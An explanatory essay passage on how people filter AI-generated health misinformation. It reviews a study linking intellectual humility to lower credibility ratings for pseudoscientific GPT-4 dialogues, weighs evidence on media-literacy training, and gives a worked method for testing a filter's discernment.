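Some people can reject AI-generated nonsense without recognising that an AI wrote it. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) gave each of 99 Polish students one of three GPT-4 dialogues about exercise and mental health. One was accurate, one made plausible but unsupported claims, such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and one claimed that muscles' electromagnetic fields realign the nerves. The students rated the accurate dialogue 5.3 out of 7 for credibility, and the other two 3.7 and 3.4.

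Before reading, the students had answered nine questions about intellectual humility, such as whether their own views on health might be wrong. Humbler students found the pseudoscience less credible (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46), but humility was almost unrelated to ratings of the accurate dialogue (−0.04). A good filter should produce this pattern, whereas general scepticism would have lowered the ratings of all three dialogues.

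About 62% of the students recognised that the dialogue involved an AI. Humbler students were no better at this, and those who recognised the AI gave about the same credibility ratings as those who didn't. The students seem to have judged the content and guessed its source separately.

Rządeczka and colleagues conclude that strengthening people's judgement of content would be better than teaching them to detect AI. Their evidence is too weak to support this broad recommendation. Only 33 students read each dialogue, and a direct comparison of the correlations for the accurate and the most extreme dialogue found no statistically significant difference. An analysis that pooled the two pseudoscientific dialogues did find a significant difference, but the researchers call that result suggestive. Humble students may also have known more science. And the researchers did not tell students who was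 speaking or what the speaker wanted, so the experiment tested only students' guesses about the source, not the value of judging a known one.

The content was also unusually easy to judge here, because some of the claims were obviously absurd. A student would find it much harder to spot a false figure in an argument about a new drug.

### Whether training makes people discerning or only sceptical

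The evidence on media literacy training is mixed. Guay and colleagues cite a 2020 trial by Andrew Guess and others in which digital media literacy training made people in the United States and India better at telling mainstream news from false news. But *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable result from experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation reduced false beliefs, but they also made people more sceptical, including of accurate information.

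The two findings are compatible because training can reduce belief in false news a lot and in true news a little, which increases both discernment and scepticism. Whether people's beliefs become more accurate then depends on how much of what they read is true, as with the filter that cut misleading messages by 60% and accurate ones by 30%.

Warnings about AI can also lead people to discount accurate arguments. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, claims of political bias weakened accurate corrections by up to 28%. Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly lower trust in generative AI, which is encouraging, but people can keep their general trust and still discount an accurate argument from the chatbot they are talking to. To test for this, researchers would have to give the same warning to people talking with an accurate chatbot and to people talking with a misleading one.

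Courses that teach only the signs of a falsehood probably encourage students to distrust all claims, because students learn many reasons to reject a claim but no reasons to accept one. A better exercise would mix true and false claims, and students would lose marks for rejecting the true ones.

### Testing your own filter

A person or an institution can check a filter with a list of claims and a few hours' work:

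1. Collect at least 20 true and 20 false claims of the kind the filter has to handle. They should be claims you can settle without it, from official statistics, for example, or from predictions whose outcome is now known. Include true claims you dislike and false ones you would like to believe.
2. Have someone else shuffle them and hide the answers. Put each claim to the filter in the form it would normally arrive, with its speaker and argument, and record whether the filter admits or rejects it.
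3. Compare the decisions with the answers, and count how often the filter was right when it admitted a claim and how often when it rejected one.

Suppose the filter admits 16 of the 20 true claims and 4 of the 20 false ones. Its discernment is 80% minus 20%, or 60 percentage points. A filter that admits or rejects everything would score zero. With so few claims, chance could move the result by about 25 points either way. Using a hundred claims of each kind would reduce that margin to about 11 points.

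The half-and-half list measures discernment, but the filter's accuracy in daily use also depends on what people send it. The table applies the same success rates to 100 ordinary messages.

| Messages | Admitted | Share of admitted messages that are true | Rejected | Share of rejected messages that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 true, 30 false | 62 | 90% | 38 | 37% |
| 30 true, 70 false | 38 | 63% | 62 | 10% |

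When most messages are true, more than a third of the messages the filter rejects are also true, so its user should recheck any important ones. When most messages are false, the user can safely ignore the rejected messages but should check the admitted ones before acting on them.

An institution also has to check what its filter rejects, because people can't complain about true messages they never saw. A forum that removes suspected AI posts could pick 30 removed posts at random each month and ask someone who knows the subject to check their claims. If many are true, the forum could label such posts instead of deleting them, or limit the rule to subjects where most of the removed posts were wrong.

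Someone who discounts messages rather than blocking them can write down how likely she thinks each of a source's claims is before and after reading the argument for it. Once she knows which claims are true, she adds up how far she moved towards the truth and subtracts how far she moved away from it. If the total is negative, she should discount that source more heavily. If it is well above zero, she may be discounting the source too much.
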